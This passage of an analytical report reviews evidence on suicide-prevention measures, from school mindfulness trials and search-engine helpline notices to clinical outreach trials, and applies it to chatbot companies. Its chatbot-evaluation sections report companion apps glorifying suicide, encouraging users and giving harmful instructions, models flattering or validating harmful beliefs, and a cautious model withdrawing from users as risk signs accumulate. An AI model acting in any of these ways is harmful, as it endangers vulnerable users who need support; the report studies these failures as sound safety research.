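YAM's success doesn't mean that mental health lessons generally work. *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of universal school-based mindfulness training* (Kuyken, Ball and colleagues, 2022) reports on the MYRIAD trial, which tested mindfulness, a practice of paying calm attention to one's thoughts, feelings and surroundings, in 85 British schools with 8,376 pupils. The researchers randomly assigned about half the schools to add ten mindfulness lessons and the rest to continue their usual social and emotional teaching. The pupils were about 12 at the start. After a year, the researchers compared the two groups' risk of depression, social and emotional functioning, and well-being.

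The differences were 0.02 standard deviations or less on all three measures, and the confidence intervals ruled out a benefit larger than about 0.07. Kuyken and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.2, so the sample was large enough to show that the lessons had little or no benefit on these measures. They nevertheless estimated an 83% probability that the lessons were cost-effective at £20,000 for each additional year in full health. A cheap program can pass that kind of test even when its benefit is too small to distinguish from chance, so a company that defends a feature because it costs almost nothing has not shown that the feature helps.

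Jones, Ball and colleagues published the two-year results in November 2026 in *Longer term impact of universal school-based mindfulness training*. They again found no advantage in depression risk or functioning. In the larger of two groups of schools, well-being was one point higher on a scale from 14 to 70, but fewer than half of that group's pupils took part in the follow-up, largely because of the pandemic. Small negative effects seen after one year had disappeared. Teachers reported some lasting benefits, but Jones and colleagues concluded that the lessons, as delivered in the trial, were not indicated for 11- to 14-year-olds.

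Pupils already at higher risk of mental health problems seem to have gained least. According to Jones and colleagues, *School-based mindfulness training in early adolescence* (Montero-Marin, Allwood and colleagues, 2022) found that these pupils engaged less with the training and responded less to it. Jones and colleagues discuss two ways such a program might harm someone. It could draw a distressed pupil's attention to painful feelings without enough help in managing them, although the evidence for this is weak. Or the pupil may need something more individual than a whole-class lesson.

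WISE Teens, an Australian course in emotional skills, had a worse result. It adapted dialectical behavior therapy, a structured treatment that includes training in managing intense emotions. According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, some earlier school programs with 20 to 30 sessions had shown benefits, though others had not. WISE Teens had eight sessions, to fit into a school term.

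The study compared 563 pupils who took the course with 508 who had their usual classes. Hedrih (2023) reported in *Study highlights potential adverse effects of universal school-based mental health programs* that the course failed to improve pupils' emotional well-being or relationships. Immediately afterward, their mental health indicators had worsened relative to those of the other pupils. The researchers did not assign pupils at random, so the groups may have differed in ways that affected the outcome. The Prevention Services Clearinghouse, a US government program that grades such evidence, gave the study its lowest quality rating in its *WISE Teens* review. The study therefore raises the possibility of harm but is not good evidence of how often it happens.

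Both programs gave everyone a shortened or simplified version of techniques that had some record of helping people. A chatbot company might do the same by adding a breathing exercise or a daily mood question. MYRIAD and WISE Teens suggest that Rose was right to demand evidence before anyone gives such measures to a whole population.

### Helpline notices in search engines

Search engines began adding helpline notices to suicide-related results in 2010. Search terms on a list trigger these notices, as they might trigger a simple flag, but everyone who types the same words gets the same notice.

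Cheng and Yom-Tov compared Google, which displayed notices in the United States, Britain, Hong Kong and Taiwan, with Bing, which displayed them only in the United States and Britain. If the notices changed what people searched for next, Google and Bing users should have behaved differently in Hong Kong and Taiwan, but they did not differ significantly. In Hong Kong, 75% of Google users and 70% of Bing users made another suicide-related search. In Taiwan, 76% and 80% did.

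Clicking on the notice made little difference either. Of the people who clicked, 38.6% later made another suicide-related search, compared with 40.1% of those who did not. Cheng and Yom-Tov found no sign that the notices did harm and recommend keeping them.

Search logs, however, are a poor measure of whether a helpline notice works. Someone may call the number without leaving a trace in the log, or feel better after the call and still search for suicide the next day. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, mention reports that notices increased calls to the US hotline by 10% in some cases. They also describe "banner blindness", the tendency to overlook anything that looks like a banner.

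Onie and colleagues tested whether advertisements could reach people whom the notices did not. In the United States, their advertisement appeared 16,505 times over 16 days in 2019 and led to 101 calls to the national hotline, at about $14 per call. Many of those pages probably also had a notice, so some people seem to have ignored it and then called through the advertisement. But only 0.6% of appearances led to a call, and the study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many callers would have called anyway.

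A second campaign, in Australia, directed people to a website with personal stories and calming activities as well as helplines. People who had searched for help clicked on the advertisement 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% for those whose searches expressed suicidal thoughts or intent. Offers of help may therefore appeal less to people in greater need.

The other content on the page may matter more than the notice. When a larger share of the pages Bing displayed discouraged suicide, people were more likely to search for prevention information over the next seven days (hazard ratio 1.18). Cheng and Yom-Tov found no other factor with this association. However, a larger share of these pages was also associated with a very slight increase in searches for methods. For a chatbot, the equivalent of the page's other content is the reply itself.

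### Break reminders, time limits and nudges

There is little evidence on whether break reminders protect anyone. When OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it had added them to ChatGPT, it published detailed measurements of the model's replies but no results for the reminders. Even a finding that people took more breaks would not show that the reminders protect them, since someone in despair might spend the break alone with the same thoughts.

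Time limits do not rely on the user's cooperation, so they should reduce use of the product more reliably. But a user who reaches the limit can open another chatbot, and the limit may cut off hours of use that were helping. Neither measure can do much for someone whose crisis comes in a short conversation.

The closest evidence on light interruptions comes from *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check each reply from ChatGPT or Claude and shows a small warning if it finds a problem, such as overconfidence, flattery or a claim to have human feelings. The 45 participants all used chatbots for at least an hour a day. In the first week the extension recorded problems without showing warnings, and in the second week it showed them.

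Afterward, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that the tool had made them more aware of potential harms. Their behavior changed much less. Of the replies in which the tool had found a problem, participants challenged, corrected or checked 8.7% when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that was not significant across participants. They also reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week, possibly because they relied on the tool to catch mistakes. One participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", which could be dangerous if the tool missed something.

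The study had no separate control group, so the two weeks may have differed for other reasons. Participants could also earn up to $40 for rating the warnings, which probably made them pay more attention than ordinary users would. Most importantly for suicide prevention, only one of the 1,075 conversations was about mental health.

The ratings suggest a problem with using nudges against emotional reliance. Participants found 80% of the warnings about overconfidence helpful, but only 58% of those about flattery and 42% of those about a chatbot presenting itself as human. The tool flagged problems in 44% of replies during the second week, so people could easily learn to ignore its warnings. A lonely user may also not welcome a warning that a sympathetic reply is flattery, even if the warning is correct.

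### Better default replies

Changing how the model answers does not require users to notice a message or act on it. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80% in real use, depending on the subject. Clinicians also compared the new model with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

| Subject | Fewer unsatisfactory replies in real use | Fewer unsatisfactory replies according to clinicians |
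|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 80% | 42% |
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the real-use figures compare the update with the August version of GPT-5 and cover ordinary conversations as well as hard ones. Still, clinicians saw a smaller improvement in every category, and it was about half as large for emotional reliance. Their ratings are the better evidence, because OpenAI wrote the standards, trained the model to meet them and estimated the real-use results itself. For real use, OpenAI also reports only the percentage reduction in unsatisfactory replies, not how often they occurred before or after the update.

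All these figures measure replies, not whether fewer users attempted suicide, felt less hopeless or became less isolated, and a 65% reduction in unsatisfactory replies does not mean a 65% reduction in harm. Suppose 2% of suicide attempts by the example service's users would not have happened if every reply had been satisfactory. If all unsatisfactory replies are equally harmful, removing 65% of them would prevent 1.3% of all attempts. Under the assumptions used earlier, that is less than half of what a targeted measure would prevent if it reached every true case and reduced their attempts by 25%. If the share is 10% instead of 2%, the update would prevent 6.5% of all attempts, much more than the targeted measure would, but nobody knows which share is closer to the truth.

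Independent tests show that the quality of replies still varies widely between products. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports on 960 simulated conversations in which the user had suicidal thoughts or explicit plans. Most of the researchers work for a Singapore government agency. They tested the public versions of the products between May and July 2026, with any instructions and safeguards the companies had added. They used another AI model, GPT-5.4, to check for nine kinds of harmful behavior, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people.

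| Product | Harmful behaviors per 20-turn conversation | Conversations with at least five |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI and Replika, companion apps | 12.0 to 17.4 | 58% to 95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 4.5 | 28% to 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10% to 23% (range for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 together) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10% to 23% (range for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 together) |

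(The average for Gemini is calculated from the averages for the other general chatbots and for all four together.) Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behavior in almost half of their conversations, although Liao and colleagues describe these as isolated misjudgments. At the planning stage, the companion apps sometimes glorified suicide, encouraged the user to go further or gave harmful instructions. A person refused by one chatbot may therefore get an answer from another, which also weakens the comparison between a refusal and a barrier.

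The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviors, but their review doesn't show whether the AI judge applied those definitions correctly to conversations. Only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care". The simulated users lived in Singapore and sometimes wrote in Singlish, a local form of English that some models may understand less well. These problems could change the scores but seem unlikely to explain the gap between 1.4 and the companion apps' average of 15.1.

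Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, also found large differences between models. They ran 810 simulated conversations with nine somewhat older models and tried to provoke bad replies. On a scale from 1 (no concerning behavior) to 10 (clearly harmful), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 and the next best model, GPT-5, scored 3.02. Because Claude models had both played the users and judged the replies, the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in those roles. Its score rose to 1.9, still the lowest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except Grok.

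Concerning behavior increased over the course of a conversation, and it was worst when an apparently supportive reply reinforced the user's particular problem. Reassurance that comforts one person might help another avoid something they need to face. Agreement that helps someone who doubts herself might encourage a person in a manic state to take a serious risk. A single style of reply for everyone can therefore harm some users even if it works well on average. The company can improve the default style, but a good default also has to adapt to the user.

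Making a model more cautious can create a different problem. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 mental health professionals and trainees played clients who revealed one risk factor after another, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, and then rated 829 replies from OLMo-2-32b, an open model. As the signs of risk accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking. It also often failed to acknowledge the risk explicitly.

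Other models may behave differently, but many safety tests would miss this problem. Liao and colleagues' system, for example, rates a conversation "green" if it contains no harmful behavior, even if the chatbot offers no adequate support. A company that trained its model only to avoid harmful statements could improve its score while teaching the model to withdraw from people in danger. Judd and colleagues cite research in which asking patients about suicide did not cause suicidal thoughts and may have reduced them. That research involved clinicians, but it gives companies a reason to test a default reply that asks directly about suicide and keeps the conversation going.

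## What trials show about help for people identified as at risk

When a user says yes to a chatbot's question about suicide, or is flagged as at risk, the company has to decide what help to offer. Health services have tried everything from automated messages to a year of phone calls for people they identified as at risk. Some of these seem to have reduced suicide attempts, but one seems to have increased self-harm.

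### Online messages and skills lessons

The closest test of light, automated help for flagged users is the Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial (SPOT), which Gregory Simon and colleagues published as *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). It included 18,882 outpatients in four American health systems who had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half of the previous 14 days in a routine depression questionnaire. The researchers identified them from health records and randomly assigned them to three groups without first asking whether they wanted help.

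One group continued with its usual care and never heard about the trial. The other two were invited through their health system's online messaging and reminded if they did not answer. The care management group was offered regular checks of suicide risk, with advice on follow-up care and encouragement to attend it. The skills training group was offered an online course with videos and messages from a coach. The course taught mindfulness, mindfulness of a current emotion, acting against an emotion's urge, and slow breathing. These four skills come from dialectical behavior therapy, the treatment that WISE Teens shortened for schools. Both programs lasted up to a year.

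| Group | People analyzed | Self-harm within 18 months | Hazard ratio compared with usual care (97.5% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 6,187 | 162 people (3.10%) | |
| Care management | 6,230 | 172 people (3.27%) | 1.07 (0.84 to 1.37) |
| Skills training | 6,227 | 206 people (3.92%) | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.64) |

The percentages are higher than simple division would give because they account for people who left the health systems early. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and for rare events it is close to a relative risk. Offering the skills course therefore raised the risk of self-harm by about 29%, or eight more people in every 1,000. The interval almost reaches 1, so the true increase could be very small, but a benefit is unlikely.

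In the SPOT trial, care management made no significant difference to the risk of self-harm. The confidence interval rules out a reduction of more than 16%, slightly below the 17% that Ross and colleagues assumed for safety plans and phone calls in their cost model. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because SPOT counted some self-harm without intent to die.

These results measure the effect of offering people help, whether or not they accepted it. Only 31% of the care management group and 39% of the skills group ever took part. A company deciding whether to show flagged users an exercise also needs to know the effect of offering it, since many users would ignore it.

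### Why the skills course may have done harm

*Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed, 2021) considered whether the increase in recorded self-harm was real. People in contact with a coach might have been more willing to go to a hospital after harming themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. The records would then show more self-harm even if no more had happened.

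This explanation should matter less for self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, because people have less choice about seeking care. For those events, the hazard ratio was 1.34, slightly higher than for self-harm overall, but the interval ran from 0.94 to 1.91. When the researchers also counted injuries not confirmed as self-harm, the ratio fell to 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). Differences in recording may therefore explain part of the increase, but probably not all of it.

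Another possibility is that the course discouraged people. According to the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022), self-harm was most common among people who started either program and stopped within three months, and least common among those who actively declined. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* quotes the researchers' suggestion that dissatisfaction with such limited help led some patients to "become more discouraged". Someone who tries a breathing exercise on a terrible night and feels no better might conclude that nothing will work.

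The participation figures fit the explanation that a brief, disappointing attempt may do harm. About 1,650 people in the skills group started and stopped within three months, about five times as many as in the care management group (about 315). But people chose whether to continue, and those who stopped early may already have been in a worse state.

The course was also a very small part of the original treatment, which combines individual and group therapy. Earlier trials that found benefits typically enrolled a few hundred volunteers, whereas SPOT offered a much weaker version to thousands of people who had not asked for it. Simon and Shortreed wondered whether they had skipped an intermediate step. Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon suggested in an editorial that the delivery method may have failed, rather than the underlying therapies, according to Psychiatric News' *Two Low-Intensity Outreach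 Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022).

Simon emphasized that the researchers could not immediately tell how a patient reacted to a message, and he thought they should not keep contacting someone who found the messages unhelpful. A chatbot can try something else when a user answers "that doesn't help", whereas a banner with a breathing exercise cannot adapt to the user's response.

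SPOT's safety monitoring also shows how leaving out people who decline help can distort a comparison. An ethics board had ruled that interim checks could not include outcomes for people who actively refused a program. These people had the lowest risk, and the usual care group had no program to refuse, so excluding them made both programs look worse. In 2019 a check suggested increased risk, but the signal fell below the agreed threshold once the programmers added the refusers back, and the trial continued. A company would introduce a similar bias if it compared users who opened a helpline banner with users who never saw one.

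Everyone in SPOT had access to specialist mental health care, as the Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Outreach Programs vs. Usual Care for Self-Harm Prevention* notes, but many chatbot users do not. Because they have no other help, a light offer of help could benefit them more, or could discourage them more if it fails. SPOT doesn't show which is more likely, but it does show that a gentle exercise is not automatically safe for people at risk.

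### Screening with and without follow-up calls

In ED-SAFE, a study of eight American emergency departments, more intensive help gave better results. Miller, Camargo and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide Prevention in an Emergency Department Population*, followed 1,376 adults who had attempted suicide or had active suicidal thoughts in the previous week. Each department first gave its usual care, then began screening every patient for suicide risk, and finally added an intervention for patients at risk.

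The intervention began in the emergency department, where a doctor did a further risk assessment and patients filled in a safety plan themselves. Over the next year, a trained adviser called each patient up to seven times, for 10 to 20 minutes each time. The calls covered risk, personal goals, treatment and plans for staying safe. The adviser could also make up to four calls to a partner, relative or friend the patient had named.

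| Phase | Patients | Attempted suicide within a year | Attempts per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 497 | 22.9% | 0.45 |
| Screening | 377 | 21.5% | 0.44 |
| Screening plus intervention | 502 | 18.3% | 0.31 |

Screening alone made almost no difference to the risk of attempting suicide (relative risk 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 1.20). With the intervention, the relative risk was 0.80 (0.63 to 1.02), or one fewer person attempting suicide for every 22 treated. This result narrowly missed statistical significance, but it became significant when the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients in each phase (hazard ratio 0.73, 0.55 to 0.97). The total number of attempts fell by about 30%.

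The evidence that the intervention adds benefit beyond screening is weaker than it appears from these figures. Comparing the last two phases directly, using the published counts, gives a relative risk of 0.85, with an interval of about 0.65 to 1.11. The phases also took place at different times, and the researchers did not randomly assign patients to them, so other changes could have contributed, although Miller and colleagues knew of no major change in the treatment of suicidal patients during those years.

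Screening found more people at risk, but the researchers followed only patients whose risk clinicians had already noticed. This was like a company testing a second classifier that flags the same users as the first. The study therefore could not show whether screening helps people whom staff would otherwise have missed.

Patients received much less of the intervention than its designers intended. Only 61% completed at least one call, though the median among them was six. Of those who completed the first call, 37% remembered receiving a written safety plan. Doctors recorded using the standard second assessment in about 4% of cases. The benefit, if it was real, may therefore have come mainly from the calls, or even from the voicemails and letters advisers sent to people they could not reach.

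The calls to a relative or friend are the closest parallel in these studies to an alert like Trusted Contact's. Involving one was optional, and only 20% of patients in the intervention phase had a relative or friend who completed at least one. The study cannot separate the effect of these calls from that of the other calls. These calls also provided much more than a notification does, because a clinician discussed with the relative or friend how to solve problems together with the patient.

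Such help is difficult to provide on a large scale. Ten advisers, including six psychologists with doctorates, made the calls under weekly supervision. *Comparing the Acceptability and Quality of Intervention Modalities for Suicidality* reports that the program needed so many resources that hospitals struggled to sustain it without research support.

### Safety plans and brief contacts

A simpler program also used a safety plan and phone calls, but less of each. In a 2018 study, Barbara Stanley and colleagues compared 1,186 patients who received the program at five veterans' emergency departments with 454 patients who received usual care at four departments. A clinician and the patient wrote the safety plan together, listing warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Staff phoned the patient at least twice after discharge.

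Over six months, 3.0% of the patients in the program showed suicidal behavior, compared with 5.3% of the others (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95). Patients in the program were also about twice as likely to attend outpatient mental health care. The researchers did not randomly assign the departments or the patients, so the hospitals may have differed in other ways. According to Psychiatric News (2018), Stanley and colleagues said these "low-burden" methods had reduced suicidal behavior about as much as more intensive and costly therapies.

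The digital safety plan available through Claude.ai also uses safety planning, but without a clinician or follow-up calls. It might still help, but Stanley and colleagues' result is not evidence that it does. SPOT is a reason for caution because it also took skills from an effective treatment and removed most of the human contact.

Brief caring contacts keep the contact with patients but leave out most of the treatment. A hospital might send postcards, letters or short messages that express concern, with information on how to get help. Miller and colleagues describe the results as "mixed" and cite a 2015 meta-analysis by Milner, Carter and colleagues that pooled 12 trials. It found no significant reduction in the odds that someone would harm themselves again (odds ratio 0.87, 0.74 to 1.04), but about a third fewer repeat episodes per person (rate ratio 0.66, 0.54 to 0.80). The interval for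 deaths by suicide was too wide to be useful (odds ratio 0.58, 0.24 to 1.38).

Both findings can be true if contacts do little to prevent a first repeat of self-harm but help people who would otherwise harm themselves several times. A few people with many episodes can also strongly affect the second figure.

The timing of help may also matter. Inagaki, Kawashima and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active contact and follow-up interventions to prevent repeat suicide attempts* that the risk of another attempt is especially high in the first six months after an attempt. A hospital that has just treated the patient knows when that period begins, but a chatbot company usually knows only if the user mentions the attempt.

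### Acting on a prediction

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) program REACH VET uses a statistical model to identify, from health records, the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted suicide risk. It offers them help whether or not they have said anything about suicide. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the program has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017.

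A flag prompts staff to review the veteran's care and try to get in touch. They may then arrange specialist care, more mental health services or, according to GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), follow-up after missed appointments. At different points in figures McCarthy (2021) presented, staff had tried to contact between 43% and 99% of flagged veterans, and between 71% and 89% of those attempts succeeded. Staff had therefore reached about a third of flagged veterans in the worst set of figures and almost nine in ten in the best.

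McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, studied 173,313 people from before and after the program began. According to NIMH's *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*, veterans in the program completed more outpatient appointments and had more new safety plans. They also had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits, and 5% fewer documented suicide attempts. The evaluation found no difference in deaths by suicide or from any cause.

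This was not a randomized trial, and closer attention from staff could have changed which attempts appeared in the records. The result for deaths also does not show that the program fails to prevent them. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) note in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* that the earlier analysis of deaths covered only six months. Few people die by suicide in that time, even in a high-risk group.

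If the 5% reduction is real, it is worth having, but it is much smaller than the 25% assumed earlier for a targeted measure at the example service. True cases accounted for about 13% of all attempts at that service, so a program that reached all of them and reduced their attempts by 5% would prevent less than 0.7% of the total.

The VA has since developed a new version of the model. It uses 650 predictors and data from more than 7 million veterans, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*. A more accurate model might direct staff to people who need them more, but the staff would still need an effective intervention to offer.

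### Getting a clinician to act on an alert

A correct flag helps only if someone responds to it. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues tested two ways of showing a flag to clinicians in three neurology clinics (*Randomized Controlled Comparative Effectiveness Trial of Risk Model-Guided Clinical Decision Support*). Their model selected 596 of 7,732 appointments over six months. For about half of these, a window interrupted the clinician's work with a suggestion to ask about suicide. For the rest, the patient's chart included a note that the risk score was elevated.

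The clinicians decided to assess the patient in 42% of the appointments with an interruption and 4% of those with only a note (odds ratio 17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). The records contained an assessment for only 22% of the appointments with an interruption, so clinicians did not always do the assessment or did not always record it. For appointments with only a note, the share with a recorded assessment was 4%. It had been 7.7% in the same clinics a year earlier, before either kind of alert existed, so the passive note seems to have had no effect.

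The trial doesn't show that the interruptions helped patients. In the following 30 days, the records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group, which is surprising for patients selected for high risk. *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) found recorded suicidal thoughts in about one in 23 of the highest-risk cases. At that rate, the trial would have found them in about 26 cases. The earlier cases came from emergency departments, hospital wards and surgery rather than neurology clinics, so the model may have worked less well in the new setting. Patients may also have had suicidal thoughts that nobody recorded.

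Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) mentions the danger of alert fatigue, in which doctors stop paying attention to alerts because they see too many. The three clinics together had only about four to six alerts a day. Fatigue would be a much more serious problem at the example service, which has more than a million flags a week.

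### Getting a person to use a crisis service

Most flagged chatbot users receive a list of crisis resources, which helps only if they use it. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock tested whether a short automated conversation could persuade more people to use these resources. The trial took place in 2017 on Koko, which Morris co-founded. Koko was then an online network where people helped one another with stressful situations.

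Koko's classifiers and human moderators identified 1,580 users whose posts suggested a crisis. All of them saw a list of crisis resources. Users in the treatment group then rated how likely they were to try one, and only 22% answered "very likely". The others in that group could choose their reasons for not wanting to from a menu and read a short reply to each.

| Reason for not using a crisis service | Share of users who chose it |
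|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53% |
| Don't want the police called | 43% |
| Thoughts are too intense | 31% |
| Don't trust professionals | 20% |
| Don't have a phone | 14% |

The reply about the police, for example, said that crisis lines send emergency services in less than 1% of cases. Saltz and Leibowicz report that some people with experience of suicidal crises avoid helplines for fear that a call might lead to an involuntary hospital stay.

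When Koko asked users, typically about 11 hours after they saw the list, 48.9% of respondents in the treatment group and 39.8% in the control group said they had used a crisis service. The relative increase was 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%), a good result for a few automated messages. But only 41% of users answered, and people who had used a service may have been more willing to reply. If everyone who didn't answer had not used a crisis service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

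If the example service's 148,500 correctly flagged users behave like Koko's users, adding the conversation to a list of resources would lead about 6,500 to 13,500 more of them to use a crisis service each week. The range depends on how the people who didn't answer behaved. The trial did not measure whether using a service reduced distress or prevented suicide attempts.

Koko also asked people whether they were in crisis, and about a third said they weren't. Half of these said the system had misread their post, and the other half said they had written about someone else. Yet among users who said the system was wrong and later answered the follow-up, 41% reported using a crisis service, almost the same share as in the whole group. Some had presumably denied a real crisis, so a company should be careful about training its classifier as if every dismissed banner were a false flag.

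The most common reason for not calling, wanting just to chat, is particularly hard for chatbots to address because the user may already have found what she wants in the chatbot. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted suggested thinking of chatbots as gatekeepers, people trained to ask about suicide and direct others to help, rather than as emergency services. Koko's result supports a modest version of that role, in which the chatbot asks what is stopping someone from calling and responds to that worry instead of repeating the number.

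### Why English guidance rejects risk categories

In all these programs, someone had to decide who was at enough risk to receive help. In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) told clinicians not to use risk assessment scales, or categories such as low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm or to decide whom to treat or discharge.

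The reason is partly the inaccuracy described earlier and partly the effect a risk category has on a patient's care. Saltz and Leibowicz write that a person labeled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never mentioned, and that someone labeled high-risk may no longer be in distress and may be harmed by unnecessary treatment. A low-risk label is especially harmful when it becomes a reason to send someone home without help.

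NICE recommends assessing each person's needs, strengths and safety, then having the clinician and patient make a care plan together. Clinicians still discuss risk, but they ask what makes the person unsafe and what might help instead of assigning a risk category. NHS England took the same approach for mental health services in its 2025 guidance, *Staying safe from suicide*, noting that suicidal thoughts can change quickly. Two people who say they want to die could therefore receive very different help, such as treatment for depression for one and a safe place to stay for the other.

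NICE wrote its guideline for clinicians who already have a patient to assess, whereas a chatbot company still has to choose which users to interrupt or refer to a reviewer. But the company doesn't have to refuse help to users because its classifier didn't flag them. Crisis resources and a digital safety plan cost almost nothing to provide, so any user who asks for them should be able to get them. When the classifier does flag a user, the chatbot can ask what has happened and what the user needs before choosing what to offer.

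### The help matters more than the flag

SPOT gives the clearest evidence that the response to a flag affects the outcome. The trial selected everyone with the same questionnaire and randomly assigned them to three groups. People offered the skills course harmed themselves more often than people offered nothing extra. A better questionnaire would not have corrected that, and might even have sent the course to more people it could harm.

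Which features make help effective is less clear. ED-SAFE and Stanley and colleagues' program both included conversations with a trained person after the emergency visit, while SPOT relied mainly on online messages. But the patients also differed. In ED-SAFE, 23% of patients attempted suicide within a year under usual care, whereas about 3% of SPOT's patients harmed themselves in 18 months, and an effect is easier to detect where attempts are more common. ED-SAFE's patients had also come to a hospital and agreed to take part, so they may have been more ready to accept help.

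Like an emergency patient, a flagged chatbot user may be in acute distress, but like the people in SPOT, she has not asked the company to do anything. Offering her a conversation with a trained person, which she could refuse, would preserve more of what the successful programs provided than giving her an exercise or a list of phone numbers. A referral alone may not be enough, since SEYLE's screening arm referred at-risk pupils to professionals but did not significantly reduce suicide attempts.

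## Counting the costs and harms of each strategy

A conversation with a trained person takes much more time than showing a list of phone numbers, and somebody usually has to read the flagged messages first. The calculations below use invented assumptions about the example service to illustrate how large each cost could be. They do not estimate any real company's costs.

### Time spent by reviewers and users

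With 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the service's system flags about 1,147,000 users a week. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each user, the reviews take about 191,000 hours, or a 40-hour week for about 4,800 people. Each row of the table varies one assumption.

| Assumption | Flags a week | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes per flag | 1,147,000 | 191,000 | 4,800 |
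| Three minutes per flag | 1,147,000 | 57,000 | 1,400 |
| A second reviewer checks every flag the first one keeps | 1,147,000 | 237,000 | 5,900 |
| Specificity of 99.9% | 248,000 | 41,000 | 1,000 |
| Sensitivity of 80%, specificity of 95% | 5,112,500 | 852,000 | 21,300 |

Better specificity saves more time than faster reading and doesn't make reviewers more careless. Only 12.9% of the flags in the first row are correct, so reviewers spend about 77 minutes for each true case they find. At $40 an hour, review costs about $400 million a year, or $4 per user.

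These staffing figures are probably too low. Few people could read about suicide for 40 hours a week, and if reviewers worked 25 hours, the service would need about 7,600 of them. Flags also arrive at night and on weekends, at an average of 6,800 an hour. To review them within an hour, as OpenAI aims to do for Trusted Contact, the service would need about 1,100 reviewers on duty at all hours, and more at busy times.

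A population-wide notice needs no reviewers, but it takes up users' time. If all 100 million users spend five seconds a week reading one, the total is about 139,000 hours a week. It falls to about 28,000 hours if they dismiss the notice after one second, or to about 7,000 if only the 5% of users with the longest sessions see it for five seconds.

The two totals are similar, but the strategies might not prevent similar numbers of suicide attempts. Suppose, as before, that 6% of correctly flagged users would attempt suicide within a year, and that help after review reduces attempts by 17%, the figure Ross and colleagues used for safety plans and phone calls. If reviewers wrongly dismiss 15% of the true flags, one week of review would prevent about 1,290 attempts, or one for every 150 hours, not counting the time spent helping users.

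If 0.6% of the service's users attempt suicide in a year, the same share as among American adults, there are about 11,500 attempts a week. The notice would have to prevent 8% of them to match review's results per hour, which is a lot to expect from five seconds of reading. However, the system may flag the same people repeatedly. If it flags each person in four weeks of the year, review takes about 600 hours per attempt prevented, and the notice needs to prevent only 2% of attempts to match it. The comparison also treats an hour of review as equal to 720 five-second interruptions, which many people would consider less of a burden.

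### Acting on a false or unwanted flag

American schools have several years of experience acting on flags from monitoring software. Thousands of districts use products such as Gaggle or Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 companies that sell such monitoring. Ten reported using AI to flag students' activity, but only six reported having people review the flags. Two offered a crisis response by their own staff, who could contact the police at their discretion. O'Daffer and Bloss found little research on whether the monitoring works.

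Gaggle software alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. Lurye (2025) reported in *Schools are using AI to spy on students* that school officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 from homework. One student said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". Officials also said Gaggle had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and they later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts.

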